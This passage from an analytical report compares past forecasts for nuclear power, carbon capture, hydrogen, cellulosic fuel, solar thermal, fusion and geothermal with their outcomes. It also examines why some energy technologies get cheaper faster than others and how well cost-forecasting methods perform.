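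The IAEA's more recent projections have also been too high. The world had 370 GW of reactors at the end of 2006, and the agency then projected 447 to 679 GW for 2030, according to Live Science's *Nuclear Power Has Bright Future*. At the end of 2024 the total was 377 GW, with another 64 GW under construction, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*. If all of those reactors open by 2030 and no old ones close, the total will be 441 GW, just below the low projection, unless Japan and others restart idle reactors. Politics explains much of this miss. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan stopped all its reactors and restarted only some, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023.

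### Carbon capture

Carbon capture and storage means separating carbon dioxide from the gases of a power station or factory and pumping it underground. In 2008 the leaders of the G8, a group of large economies, backed an IEA goal of launching 20 large demonstration projects by 2010. In 2010 there were five, all of them running since before the leaders met, according to Eco-Business' *Global carbon capture plans lag climate target* (2010).

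By then the agency had set a larger goal. The IEA's *Technology Roadmap* (2009) for carbon capture set out a path from four projects to 100 by 2020, 850 by 2030 and 3,400 by 2050. The 100 projects would capture about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and 38 of them would be at power stations. These figures came from a scenario in which the IEA modelled the cheapest way to halve the world's emissions by 2050 and then worked out how many projects that would take. The agency did not predict that the projects would happen, and it warned that governments would have to pay billions of dollars a year for them.

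In 2020 the world had 26 commercial projects capturing almost 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to the Global CCS Institute's *Carbon Capture and Storage Technology on the Rise* (2020). That was about a quarter of the projects and an eighth of the tonnes in the roadmap. The first few years went almost to plan, with about 15 projects in 2015 against the roadmap's 18, but the steep growth that was supposed to follow did not happen. Power stations did worst. In 2020 only one large coal plant, Boundary Dam in Canada, was capturing its carbon dioxide. The other, Petra Nova in Texas, had been selling its captured gas to an oil field, and its owner switched off the equipment when oil prices collapsed.

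*Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024) compared the carbon capture projects that companies planned between 1972 and 2018 with those that opened. Measured by capacity, 88% of the projects failed, and more than 90% of those at power stations did. If companies had built all the projects they announced around 2010, the world would be able to capture about 270 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Actual capacity at the time of the study was about 40 million tonnes. By comparison, 45% of planned American nuclear capacity failed in the decade after 1972, which suggests that 88% is unusually high even for large, complicated plants.

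Governments share the blame for that wave. Britain cancelled a £1 billion competition for carbon capture plants in 2015, months before it was due to choose the winners. The same year, the US Department of Energy stopped funding FutureGen, a coal plant in Illinois that it had already abandoned once and revived. For most of the 2010s, a permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide in Europe cost less than €10, far too little to pay for capturing it.

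But plants that kept their funding failed too. At Kemper in Mississippi, a utility planned to turn coal into gas and capture most of the carbon. The budget rose from about $2.9 billion to $7.5 billion, and in 2017 the utility gave up and burned natural gas, which shale drilling had made cheap. Better policy would not have rescued the project, given its runaway costs and the cheaper fuel.

The number of operating projects then rose from 50 to 77 in a year, according to the Global CCS Institute's *Carbon capture stays the course despite global headwinds* (2025), and reached 113 in July 2026, according to its *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026). The hundredth project therefore arrived about six years late. Capacity is much further behind, because the 113 projects have a capacity of 68 million tonnes a year, less than a quarter of the roadmap's figure for 2020. The average project is about a fifth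 of the size that the IEA assumed, and the count may include some that only transport or store carbon dioxide. The goal of 850 projects by 2030 is out of reach, since the institute lists only 832 worldwide, including those in the earliest stage of planning.

Kazlou and colleagues estimated that if projects kept failing at the old rate, capture capacity in 2030 would be about 70 million tonnes a year. Capacity is already close to that, and projects able to capture another 56 million tonnes are under construction. If they all open by 2030, the total will be 124 million, compared with the 340 million that companies had planned, a failure rate of about 72%. That rate may be slightly too low, since some of the projects under construction may be newer than the plans, but companies seem to be keeping more of their promises than they did after 2010.

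### Hydrogen cars

In January 2003 President George W. Bush proposed spending $1.2 billion on hydrogen research and told Congress that the first car driven by a child born that day could be powered by hydrogen. Such a car uses a fuel cell to turn hydrogen into electricity on board and emits only water. The Department of Energy planned for car makers to decide on mass production by 2015 and have the cars in showrooms by 2020.

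Bush's prediction about hydrogen cars came true in a narrow sense. Toyota, Honda and Hyundai all offered fuel-cell cars in California, and a child born the day he spoke could have driven one in 2019. But by the end of 2020 Americans had bought or leased only about 9,000 of them, while buying more than 200,000 battery-electric cars a year.

Fuel-cell cars worked, so the forecasts were wrong mainly about what people would buy. Drivers needed filling stations, and companies would not build stations without drivers. Battery cars could charge at home, and their batteries were getting cheaper every year. In 2009 Steven Chu, then energy secretary, tried to cut most of the funding for fuel-cell cars, but Congress restored it, so a lack of government money doesn't explain the outcome.

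### Green hydrogen

Interest in hydrogen revived, this time for use in steelworks, fertiliser plants and ships. Around 2020, companies and governments began to announce huge plants to make green hydrogen, using electrolysers that run on renewable electricity. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2024) compares those announcements with the outcomes by tracking each project through successive editions of the IEA's hydrogen projects database.

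In the first draft of their study, Odenweller and Ueckerdt tracked 137 electrolyser projects due in 2022. In 2021, developers expected to install 3.19 GW in 2022, but they installed 0.15 GW. Of the announced capacity, 2% opened on time, 42% was late and 56% had disappeared from the database. The version published in Nature Energy tracked 190 projects due in 2023. Developers had announced 4.3 GW and 0.3 GW was running, which the researchers report as a 7% success rate.

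The published version also gives a rate of 6% for 2022 where the draft has 2%, but the two figures seem to measure different things. The 7% for 2023 is all the capacity that opened that year divided by what developers had announced two years before, so it includes plants announced later. Dividing the draft's 0.15 GW by 3.19 GW in the same way gives 5%, close to the published 6%. Almost none of the capacity announced in 2021 for 2023 opened on time. About 86% was late and 14% disappeared. The higher figures are therefore better for estimating how much hydrogen capacity will open in total, while the chance that a particular announced plant will open on schedule has been close to zero.

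A delayed plant may still open, so these rates are not directly comparable with the 88% for carbon capture, which covers capacity that never came online.

Announcements become only slightly more reliable once a company has made a final investment decision, which commits its money to the project. Of the capacity planned for 2023 that had such a decision or was under construction in 2022, only 8% opened on schedule. None of the planned capacity without a decision did. By 2023, companies had announced 422 GW for 2030, and 97% of it had no investment decision.

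Hydrogen developers had announced more than 12 GW of electrolyser capacity for 2024, but the world's total reached only 2 GW that year, according to the IEA's *The hydrogen sector continues to grow despite persistent barriers and project cancellations*. So the pandemic and Europe's energy crisis, which Odenweller and Ueckerdt had suggested as possible explanations, were not the only causes of the poor results in 2022 and 2023.

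Meanwhile, the IEA cut the electrolyser capacity needed by 2030 in its scenario for net-zero emissions by 2050, from 850 GW in the 2021 edition to 720 GW in 2022 and 590 GW in 2023. Odenweller and Ueckerdt attribute this to hydrogen's setbacks and the rapid progress of its competitors, especially electric vehicles and electric heating. The IEA also cut the amount of carbon capture needed in 2030, from 1.7 billion tonnes a year to 1 billion. These cuts partly explain why the gap between plans and requirements narrowed for both technologies.

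The newest data are a mixture of real growth and shrinking plans. Electrolyser capacity doubled in 2025 to more than 4 GW, with China responsible for nearly three-quarters of the additions, according to the IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026). To reach 590 GW by 2030, it would have to grow 2.7-fold every year. The plans cover all low-emissions hydrogen, which includes hydrogen made from natural gas with carbon capture:

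| Edition of the IEA's review | Announced output for 2030, million tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 49 |
| 2025 | 37 |
| 2026 | 27 |

DevelopmentAid's *Clean hydrogen growth slows but expansion continues* gives the figures for 2024 and 2025. Companies have committed money to 4.3 million of the 27 million tonnes. Last year the IEA thought that 10 million tonnes were either committed or had a strong chance of starting by 2030, but it has cut that estimate to just over 6 million. Another 22 million tonnes of announced projects cannot start by 2030 unless companies decide to invest by early 2027. The world uses more than 100 million tonnes of hydrogen a year, and low-emissions plants made almost 1 million in 2025.

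High cost is the main reason green hydrogen has fallen short of forecasts. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimated that in 2024 it cost more than seven times as much as natural gas for the same energy. Electrolysers had been getting more expensive, although forecasters had expected them to get cheaper. Odenweller and Ueckerdt calculated that building every project announced for 2030 would take $1.3 trillion in subsidies without a carbon price, while governments had announced about $0.3 trillion.

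Few customers have signed up at those prices. New purchase agreements covered about 1.7 million tonnes in 2025, with only a fifth of that under firm contracts.

Government decisions made the hydrogen shortfall worse. European governments were slow to turn their rules into law, and in October 2025 the US Department of Energy withdrew funding from planned hydrogen centres in California and the Pacific Northwest. Congress had already restricted the tax credit for clean hydrogen to plants that start construction before 2028. But developers were already missing their dates in 2022 and 2023, when governments were still adding subsidies, so the cuts can't explain those early delays.

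### Ethanol from plant waste

Most American ethanol comes from maize kernels. Cellulosic ethanol comes from stalks, straw, grass and wood, which are cheap and plentiful but hard to break down into sugar. In 2006 President Bush said the government's goal was to make it practical and competitive within six years. The next year Congress ordered fuel suppliers to use 100 million gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2010, rising to 16 billion gallons in 2022.

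The law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to lower the requirement whenever production fell short, and the agency had to do so every year. For 2012 it cut the requirement from 500 million gallons to 8.65 million, but producers made only about 20,000. Refiners had to pay for credits in place of fuel that didn't exist, and they went to court. In January 2013 a federal appeals court ruled for them because the agency had deliberately favoured a high projection to encourage fuel producers.

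For 2022 the agency set the requirement at 630 million gallons, 4% of what Congress had planned. Nearly all of the fuel was methane from landfills and manure, which the agency had decided to count as cellulosic. Producers made only a few million gallons, at most, of the liquid fuel that Congress had in mind.

This was mostly an error about cost and engineering. A law guaranteed buyers for 16 billion gallons of the fuel, and companies built plants, often with public money, but several closed. Range Fuels shut its factory in Georgia in 2011 after producing almost no ethanol. Abengoa opened a plant in Kansas in 2014 and stopped it the next year. DuPont's plant in Iowa, designed to make 30 million gallons a year, opened in 2015 and closed two years later. Bales of stalks arrived full of dirt that wore out the machinery, and enzymes and equipment cost more than planned. Oil prices also fell in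 2014, which lowered the price that any substitute for petrol could fetch.

### Solar thermal power

Concentrating solar plants use mirrors to heat a fluid, which makes steam to drive a turbine. Many store the heat in molten salt so they can generate after dark. In 2010 the IEA published a roadmap in which the world would have 148 GW of these plants by 2020 and more than 1,000 GW by 2050. The world had about 6.5 GW in 2020.

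The IEA's roadmap for solar panels, published the same year, projected about 200 GW by 2020, but the world had more than 700 GW by then. Using similar methods and assumptions about climate policy, the agency had underestimated solar panels more than threefold and overestimated the other kind of solar power more than twentyfold.

The cost of power from the mirror plants fell by about 70% between 2010 and 2023, according to IRENA. But power from solar panels became even cheaper, and developers with a sunny site chose panels. Batteries then began to supply evening power, which had been the best argument for the mirror plants. Some plants also broke down. Crescent Dunes in Nevada, which the US government backed with a $737 million loan guarantee, opened in 2015, and its salt tank leaked repeatedly before its owner went bankrupt.

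Subsidy cuts also did lasting harm to mirror plants, because the technology depended on one or two governments. Spain had built most of the world's mirror plants when it stopped support for new ones in 2012 and then cut payments to existing plants. It cut support for solar panels as well, but by then panels were cheap enough for many governments to afford, and panel makers found other customers in Germany, Italy, Japan and China. Builders of mirror plants found few other customers.

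The remaining optimists are mostly in China, where the government set a goal in late 2025 of about 15 GW by 2030. That would be a large expansion, but the total would be less than a twentieth of the 337 GW that the IEA's roadmap envisioned for that year.

### Fusion

Fusion reactors would release energy by joining light atoms, as the sun does. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control the process within two decades. A 1976 American government plan projected a demonstration plant between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget, or none if spending stayed flat. In 1980 Congress passed a law aiming for such a plant by 2000. No fusion reactor has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

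The 1976 dates for fusion depended on money that never came, as fusion researchers often point out. US spending on magnetic fusion fell steeply after the early 1980s. But a lack of money doesn't explain the missed forecasts for projects that did get their funding.

ITER, a large experimental fusion reactor that 35 countries are building in France, is the clearest example. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they planned to start the machine in 2016. In 2024 they moved the start of research to 2034, with full-power fusion experiments from 2039. In those 18 years the start date slipped by 18 years, or 12 months a year, compared with eight and a half months a year for Toyota's solid-state battery. A little of the delay is because the machine will be more complete when it starts than originally planned.

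The National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a fuel pellet, was meant to get more energy out of the pellet by 2012 than the laser light put in. It succeeded in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so a power station is still a long way off.

Private fusion companies now give much earlier dates. In 2018, Commonwealth Fusion Systems planned to have its SPARC reactor running by 2025. It is now assembling the machine and aims to start it in 2027, a short delay by the standards of the field. Helion said in 2021 that its Polaris machine would produce net electricity in 2024. In February 2026 it reported heating the fuel to 150 million degrees, but it did not report net electricity. It has a contract to supply Microsoft with power from 2028. Lockheed Martin announced in 2014 that it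 could have a compact reactor in use within ten years, but it has since ended the programme.

### Grounds for expecting a recovery

People who expect these technologies to recover have some new evidence. The IAEA has raised its nuclear projections for 2050 five years in a row, and even its low case is now 561 GW, according to Foro Nuclear. Net capacity would have to grow by about 7 GW a year to reach that, compared with 0.4 GW a year between 2006 and 2024. This may be less unlikely than it sounds, because closures elsewhere have masked the new reactors in China and India, and several governments have dropped plans to close old plants. The high case, about 990 GW, would need a building programme that no group of countries has managed since the 1980s.

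Jarad Daniels, chief executive of the Global CCS Institute, which exists to promote carbon capture, argues that the technology is proven and that projects now need an "investable business case". The plants under construction support the claim that companies will build when someone pays, but they don't show that the cost is falling.

The IEA defends hydrogen by arguing that other new industries have gone through the same cycle of excitement and retrenchment. The agency wrote that hydrogen's "bubble may be weakening, but it is far from bursting", according to Argus Media (2026), which also reports that investment rose 80% in 2025 to $8 billion. The figure in *Clean hydrogen investment reaches USD 130 billion* (2026), from the Hydrogen Council, an industry group, is total committed investment. The IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2025* (2025) acknowledges earlier waves of hype in the 1970s, the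 1990s and the early 2000s, but argues that this one is different because projects are growing quickly in size.

The comparison with other industries is weak evidence that hydrogen will recover, because solar panels recovered from a slump but cellulosic ethanol did not. Plants under construction are better evidence. The IEA says more than 2.5 GW of electrolysers are due to start in 2026, which would be the largest yearly addition so far. War in the Middle East has also raised the price of natural gas, the source of most hydrogen. The IEA thinks gas would have to stay expensive for a long time before investors changed their plans, but it expects green hydrogen in China to compete on cost by about 2030.

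Whether a technology that missed its forecast can still succeed depends partly on why it missed. Petra Nova's owner restarted its carbon capture equipment in 2023, after oil prices had recovered. Reactors that closed for political reasons can sometimes reopen, as several have in Japan. Success is harder for a technology that lost to a rival, because the rival keeps improving. Solar thermal plants must now beat solar panels with batteries, and fuel-cell cars must beat battery cars that are much cheaper than they were in 2015.

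### Forecasts and outcomes

| Technology | Who and when | Type | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | IAEA, 1980 | Forecast | 1,030–1,650 GW in 2000 | About 350 GW |
| Nuclear fission | IAEA, 2007 | Forecast range | 447–679 GW in 2030 | 377 GW at the end of 2024 |
| Carbon capture | IEA, 2009 | Scenario | 100 projects and about 300 million tonnes a year by 2020 | 26 projects and almost 40 million tonnes |
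| Fuel-cell cars | US Department of Energy, after 2003 | Target | Mass-market cars by 2020 | About 9,000 sold or leased in the US |
| Green hydrogen | Developers, 2021 | Announcements | 3.19 GW of new electrolysers in 2022 | 0.15 GW |
| Green hydrogen | Developers, 2021 | Announcements | 4.3 GW of new electrolysers in 2023 | 0.3 GW |
| Low-emissions hydrogen | Developers, 2024 | Announcements | 49 million tonnes a year by 2030 | 27 million still announced, 4.3 million committed |
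| Cellulosic fuel | US Congress, 2007 | Legal requirement | 16 billion gallons in 2022 | About 0.6 billion, nearly all of it biogas |
| Solar thermal | IEA, 2010 | Scenario | 148 GW by 2020 | About 6.5 GW |
| Fusion | US Congress, 1980 | Target | Demonstration plant by 2000 | None yet |
| Fusion | ITER partners, 2006 | Schedule | Machine running in 2016 | Now planned for 2034 |

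## Why do some energy technologies get cheaper quickly and others not?

Solar panels and battery cells, which beat their forecasts by wide margins, come out of factories by the million. Reactors, carbon capture plants and solar thermal plants, which fell far short of theirs, are large and built individually on site. In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), energy technology researchers Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt compared the learning rates of 12 low-carbon technologies (IIT Delhi, *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation*, 2020). They argue that the rates differ so much because the technologies vary in design complexity and need for customisation.

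### Complexity and customisation

Design complexity depends on how many parts a product has and how much they affect one another. In an interview with the journalist David Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt said a quick way to judge it is to ask whether an engineer can upgrade one part without changing the others. If so, the product is simple. A phone has many parts, but a bigger battery of the same voltage will work without further changes. Longer blades would eventually break a wind turbine unless engineers redesigned the rest of it.

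The need for customisation is how much builders must adapt a product to each place. A solar module looks the same in India as in Switzerland. A power station that burns farm waste has to suit the local waste, and insulation has to suit the house.

Malhotra and Schmidt sort technologies into a grid of nine boxes, with three levels of complexity and three of customisation. Solar modules are in the best corner because they are simple and standardised. Existing nuclear plants are in the opposite corner. They are complex and customised, partly because each country has its own safety rules and approval process. Wind turbines are near the middle. Early makers designed them for local winds, but later ones settled on standard platforms that they adapt to cold or desert sites. Schmidt told Roberts that battery cells are highly standardised within each chemistry. Carbon capture plants are complex, and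 power stations that burn plant matter and capture the carbon are in the same corner as existing nuclear plants.

The learning rates mostly follow the grid. The nuclear figure in the table comes from *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), a study of 107 American plants. A learning rate of −115% means the cost per kilowatt more than doubled each time cumulative capacity doubled. The solar and wind figures are from Glenk and colleagues, and the battery figures are from Ziegler and Trancik.

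| Technology | Place in the grid | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | Simple, standardised | 20% historically, 39% since 2008 |
| Lithium-ion cells | Standardised, mass-produced | 20–24% |
| Onshore wind turbines | Middle of both scales | 9% |
| Nuclear plants, United States | Complex, customised | −115% |
| Carbon capture plants | Complex | Little learning between projects, according to Malhotra |

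The table favours solar because it compares solar modules with whole reactors. The nuclear researchers who wrote the Greentech Media commentary criticised this mismatch. They also object to comparing a world price for solar with reactor costs in a single country, and think that ranking technologies by learning rate adds little insight. But whole solar plants have a high learning rate too. Their average cost fell from about $5,000 per kilowatt in 2010 to $758 in 2023 while cumulative installations grew about 40-fold, a fall of roughly 30% per doubling. No country has reported a learning rate close to that for reactors.

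### Why small, repeated units help

In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (2020), Wilson, Grubler and colleagues looked at unit size instead of design. They found that technologies with smaller units tend to have higher learning rates, and that unit size accounts for about a third of the variation in those rates. The share was the same when they excluded the savings from making each unit bigger and counted only the effect of making more units.

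A gigawatt of nuclear power can be a single reactor, while a gigawatt of solar power is about two million 500-watt panels, so panel makers get far more practice for the same capacity. Although a panel's design is simple, making one takes hundreds of steps, which gives engineers many ways to cut costs, such as slicing the silicon thinner, wasting less of it and handling the slices faster. Schmidt contrasted this with a stone axe, which he said would never get much cheaper because making one takes about five steps. He had not yet published the research behind this point.

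Small products also have shorter design cycles. A nuclear plant can take ten years from the first feasibility study to start-up, according to Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* A builder who waited for each plant's results before designing the next would get five attempts in fifty years, while a solar panel maker that could test a new process in six months would get a hundred. Reactor builders who don't wait risk repeating a mistake in several plants before they find it.

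Factory managers can also keep conditions constant, so they can tell whether a change worked. A successful change is then easy to copy, because a better machine for slicing silicon will work in any panel factory. On a building site, the weather, ground, crew and regulator may all differ from those of the last project.

Failure costs less when units are small. A panel maker that spoils a trial batch loses very little, whereas the owners of the V.C. Summer project in South Carolina had spent $9 billion when they abandoned two reactors in 2017. Wilson and colleagues examined 350 electricity projects and found that the risk of cost overruns rose with size for hydroelectric, nuclear and fuel-burning plants. The risk fell with size for solar and wind farms, presumably because a larger farm is mostly more of the same panels or turbines.

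Building bigger can save money too. Wilson and colleagues cite a finding that larger plants account for almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2024), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects*, give an example in which doubling the size of a unit and doubling the number of units each cut the cost by the same percentage, about a quarter. A company could then build a thousand 1-megawatt units or eight 125-megawatt units, and either would cut the cost per kilowatt to about 6% of its starting level. Small units have the advantage only where repetition saves more than size does. Pratama and colleagues add that companies lose the savings from size if they scale up faster than their experience allows. American utilities may have done this in the 1960s, when they ordered much larger reactors while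 still learning to build small ones.

Some jobs have no small-scale alternative. Wilson and colleagues mention long-haul flights and the manufacture of steel and cement.

### Geothermal power

Geothermal plants use hot water or steam from underground to drive a turbine. They are much smaller than reactors, and companies have built hundreds of them, but they have become more expensive to build. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026) listed all 514 plants opened since 1950 and found the construction costs of 206. They estimate a learning rate of −20%, with a 90% interval from −41% to −3%.

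Cumulative capacity has grown from 300 megawatts in 1950 to roughly 16 gigawatts, or about 5.7 doublings. At a learning rate of −20%, meaning that costs rise 20% with each doubling, plants would now cost nearly three times as much per kilowatt as they did at the start. Across the estimate's interval, the total increase ranges from less than 20% to about sevenfold. Many early plants cost around $3 per watt in 2024 dollars, and several recent ones cost more than $10. Leaving out the smallest plants hardly changes the result. Adjusting for exchange rates moves the estimate to −14% and widens the interval, which in some versions of the calculation includes zero, or no change in cost.

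Mueller and colleagues also interviewed 51 geothermal experts and identified six factors behind these costs. Developers used the hottest and most accessible sites first, so later plants need deeper wells or get less energy from them. Projects involve many specialists who depend on one another's work, which slows each round of improvement. Rock and water vary so much that lessons from one reservoir may be useless at the next. Drilling knowledge is largely unwritten, and one interviewee said a crew needs two years to become fully effective. Rules on earthquakes and groundwater differ from place to place and have multiplied. The oil and gas industry lowers costs by supplying trained drillers, equipment and geological data, but developers lose that help where the industry declines.

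| Country | Learning rate | Main reasons, according to Mueller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +18% | Large, uniform reservoirs, stable rules, oil and gas skills |
| Germany | +3% | Expensive early experiments, then repeated work in the same reservoirs |
| Kenya | +3% | Projects close together in place and time |
| Philippines | −7% | Cheaper plants in old fields, dearer ones in new fields |
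| Türkiye | −9% | Projects close together in place and time |
| Indonesia | −36% | Worse geology and more remote sites |
| New Zealand | −53% | Later plants in deeper, more difficult reservoirs |

The American figure is uncertain, since Mueller and colleagues are only 70% confident that it is above zero. Still, the differences between countries support the idea that geothermal knowledge is local. Five of the seven countries have rates between −9% and +18%, so the global figure may partly reflect a shift toward building in expensive countries such as Germany. Mueller and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier studies, which had found learning rates between −29% and −100%.

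Geothermal power is weaker evidence for the grid of complexity and customisation than it first seems. Varied rock, unwritten skills and changing rules are all forms of complexity or customisation, but running out of good sites is neither. Even an oil company drilling simple, standard wells would pay more as the easy fields ran out. In New Zealand and Indonesia, where geothermal costs rose fastest, the main problem was running out of good sites.

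The International Energy Agency's 2024 report on geothermal energy used experts' estimates to project cost cuts of up to 80% by 2035. That is hard to reconcile with the history of geothermal costs, but the projection is for new kinds of plant, so the poor record of conventional plants doesn't refute it. Enhanced systems fracture hot rock so that water can flow through it, and closed-loop systems circulate a fluid through sealed wells. Both should work in many places that lack natural hot water.

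Mueller and colleagues asked 11 experts to rate the three designs and converted the answers to a scale from 1 to 3, where lower scores suggest faster learning.

| Design | Complexity | Need for customisation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Enhanced | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Closed-loop | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The new designs need about as much customisation as the old one and are more complex. Closed-loop systems, for example, need more than ten times as much drilling. Mueller and colleagues therefore doubt that either design will get cheaper quickly worldwide, though they think costs could fall substantially in places like the United States. They find it plausible that the cost of enhanced systems will fall by 50–75% by 2050, as an American study projects.

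At the American learning rate of 18%, cutting costs by 80% by 2035 would take about eight doublings of capacity. If the world started with 100 megawatts of enhanced plants, it would need about 27,000 megawatts by 2035, far more than today's total geothermal capacity. In 2024 the world added 200 megawatts of geothermal capacity of all kinds. The agency's figure could still come true if the first few projects bring unusually large savings, but past geothermal learning rates give little reason to expect it.

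### Why American reactors became more expensive

American reactors cost far more than their builders planned, and a popular explanation is that utilities kept changing the design. Eash-Gates and colleagues tested this by tracking the costs of individual designs. One set of industry guidelines assumes that once companies have built 8 gigawatts of a design, costs fall 6% each time the total built doubles. Four American designs passed that threshold, and costs rose for all four. The first plant was the cheapest in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth. But plants with the same reactor still differed in other ways, so none of the four designs produced a series of identical plants.

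Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one common type of nuclear plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, which include head-office engineers, site supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, made up 72% of the increase. In 1988, analysts working for the US Department of Energy blamed rising costs on many new safety rules, design changes during construction and low worker morale.

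The researchers also modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that holds in radioactive material during an accident. Between 1976 and 1987 its design stayed the same, but workers installed steel about 40% more slowly and concrete about 50% more slowly. Interviews from the period suggest that skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because tools or materials were missing or another crew was in the way.

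After 1987, nuclear containment buildings became more expensive mainly because of their design. Westinghouse, the reactor maker, introduced a plant that can cool itself in an emergency without operators' help. This cooling required air to flow between the building's steel and concrete layers, so each layer had to stand on its own, and the steel had to be five times thicker. The building's direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017.

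Westinghouse's new design also used prefabricated wall modules, which should have moved work from the site to the factory, but crews on site still had to join the modules and do the welding, piping and cabling. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, they installed steel three to four times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assume, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. Companies that want to build small reactors in factories hope to avoid this problem, but they will only if little work remains on site.

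Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the rise in the cost of nuclear containment buildings to safety inspections and procedures that interfered with construction. They attribute roughly another 30% to changes in design and working methods that came from research and development, and most of the rest to problems such as poor morale and late supplies. Safety concerns also influenced the design, so their full effect was probably greater than 30%. The containment building's direct costs were only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so this breakdown doesn't fully explain the rise in plant costs.

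Some countries have avoided the American pattern. South Korea's reactors became cheaper, according to Greentech Media. A single utility owns, designs and builds them, usually in pairs and often with four to eight on a site, whereas in the United States dozens of utilities hired dozens of construction firms. Malhotra accepts that South Korea and France achieved some learning, though far less than solar did. A reactor's place in the grid therefore depends partly on how a country organises its industry, which a government can change more easily than the physics.

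### Did the researchers sort the technologies after the fact?

By 2020 everyone knew that solar panels had become cheap and reactors had not, so Malhotra and Schmidt could have classified each technology to match its record. Their categories are loose enough to allow this. A laptop, for example, counts as fairly simple despite its many parts because they fit together in predictable ways. Under their rules, a complicated design should slow a technology's fall in cost, but a complicated production process should speed it up. Someone who already knew the learning rates could use these rules to explain almost any of them.

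A technology's position on the grid can also change. Wind turbines became more standardised as the industry grew, so a technology may look standardised because it succeeded. Malhotra and Schmidt recognised part of the problem and asked researchers to develop ratings that others could reproduce. They have since worked on measuring complexity from patent texts, but Malhotra told Roberts that he was less sure how to measure customisation.

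In *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture*, Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2024) use the grid to make cost projections that they can check. They divide a technology into components and ask experts to rate each one's complexity and need for customisation. They then give each component a range of learning rates from mature technologies with similar ratings. By computer, they draw from these ranges many times and add up the component costs to produce a range of future costs.

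Suppose half of a $100 machine is standard equipment with a learning rate of 20%, and the other half is site work with a learning rate of 5%. After five doublings, the machine costs $55. A forecaster who applied the 20% rate to the whole machine would expect $33.

Sievert and colleagues tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants. The projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%, according to Mueller and colleagues. This is better evidence than the original grid, because the experts rated parts instead of guessing prices. The solar thermal result is the most persuasive, because those plants are large and few, and a forecaster who judged them by their commercial failure might not have expected their costs to fall so much.

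The test doesn't fully remove the problem of hindsight, because the experts gave their ratings after the costs were known, and Malhotra and Schmidt had used solar panels to develop the grid. A wide range is also more likely to overlap with the outcome. Schmidt co-authored the grid, the test and the geothermal study, so a check by an unconnected group would be more useful than another from Zurich.

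Sievert and colleagues have also projected costs for direct air capture, a technology that removes carbon dioxide from the open air and whose eventual cost is still unknown. They project that removing a tonne will cost $341 to $374, depending on the design, once the world can capture a billion tonnes a year. Across the designs, the 90% ranges extend from $226 to $835. An earlier conference paper, *Projecting future costs of direct air capture for deep decarbonization* (2023), concluded that a cost below $100 was unlikely at that scale. The US government's goal is $100.

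Other forecasters often applied solar's learning rate to these machines, which Schmidt considers a mistake. He thinks the grid is too coarse to separate a learning rate of 12% from one of 15%, but can separate roughly 10% from 20% or more. That is still useful, because after ten doublings a technology with a 10% learning rate costs 35% of its starting price, and one with a 20% rate costs 11%.

### Cases that fit badly

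Twelve technologies are few for a grid with nine boxes, and only three were used to test it. Offshore wind is an awkward case because British and American costs rose sharply after 2021, even though its turbines are much like those on land and developers put up dozens of identical ones at each site. Foundations at sea need more customisation, but that was also true in the 2010s, when prices were falling. The grid leaves out interest rates and steel prices, which help explain the rise.

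Electrolysers also fit this pattern badly. They consist of small, repeated cells that factories can make, but they had been getting more expensive when forecasters expected them to get cheaper. Solid-state battery cells are as small and repeatable as ordinary lithium-ion ones, but their developers have been missing target dates for 15 years because making units small does little to solve a problem in the chemistry.

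The learning rates may be the weakest part of the argument. Mueller and colleagues point out that solar panels are the only technology whose learning rate is clearly positive in every study that gives a margin of error. For onshore and offshore wind, hydroelectric, nuclear, solar thermal, biomass, coal and gas plants, the margin of error in at least some studies includes zero. Researchers also disagree about how much of any fall in cost comes from production. The evidence that solar panels differ from nuclear reactors is therefore strong, but the order of the technologies between them is much less certain.

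## How accurate are the methods used to forecast technology costs?

Forecasters can predict a technology's future cost by extending its past prices or by asking specialists, and researchers have tested both methods on historical data. Extended trends usually give a fair central estimate with a very wide range around it, while specialists tend to give narrow ranges that miss the actual cost. But the tests include far more industrial chemicals than energy technologies, and they leave out products that nobody has ever bought.

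### Six formulas and 62 products

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran the first large backtest. They gathered yearly costs and production for 62 products, including transistors, beer and aluminium, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each product, they fitted six formulas to the data up to some past year and forecast costs in the later years.

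| Formula | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best, by a narrow margin |
| Wright with a delay | Cumulative production a year earlier | Much the same |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse many years ahead |
| Goddard | Production in that year alone | Worst a few years ahead |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and yearly production | Worse many years ahead |
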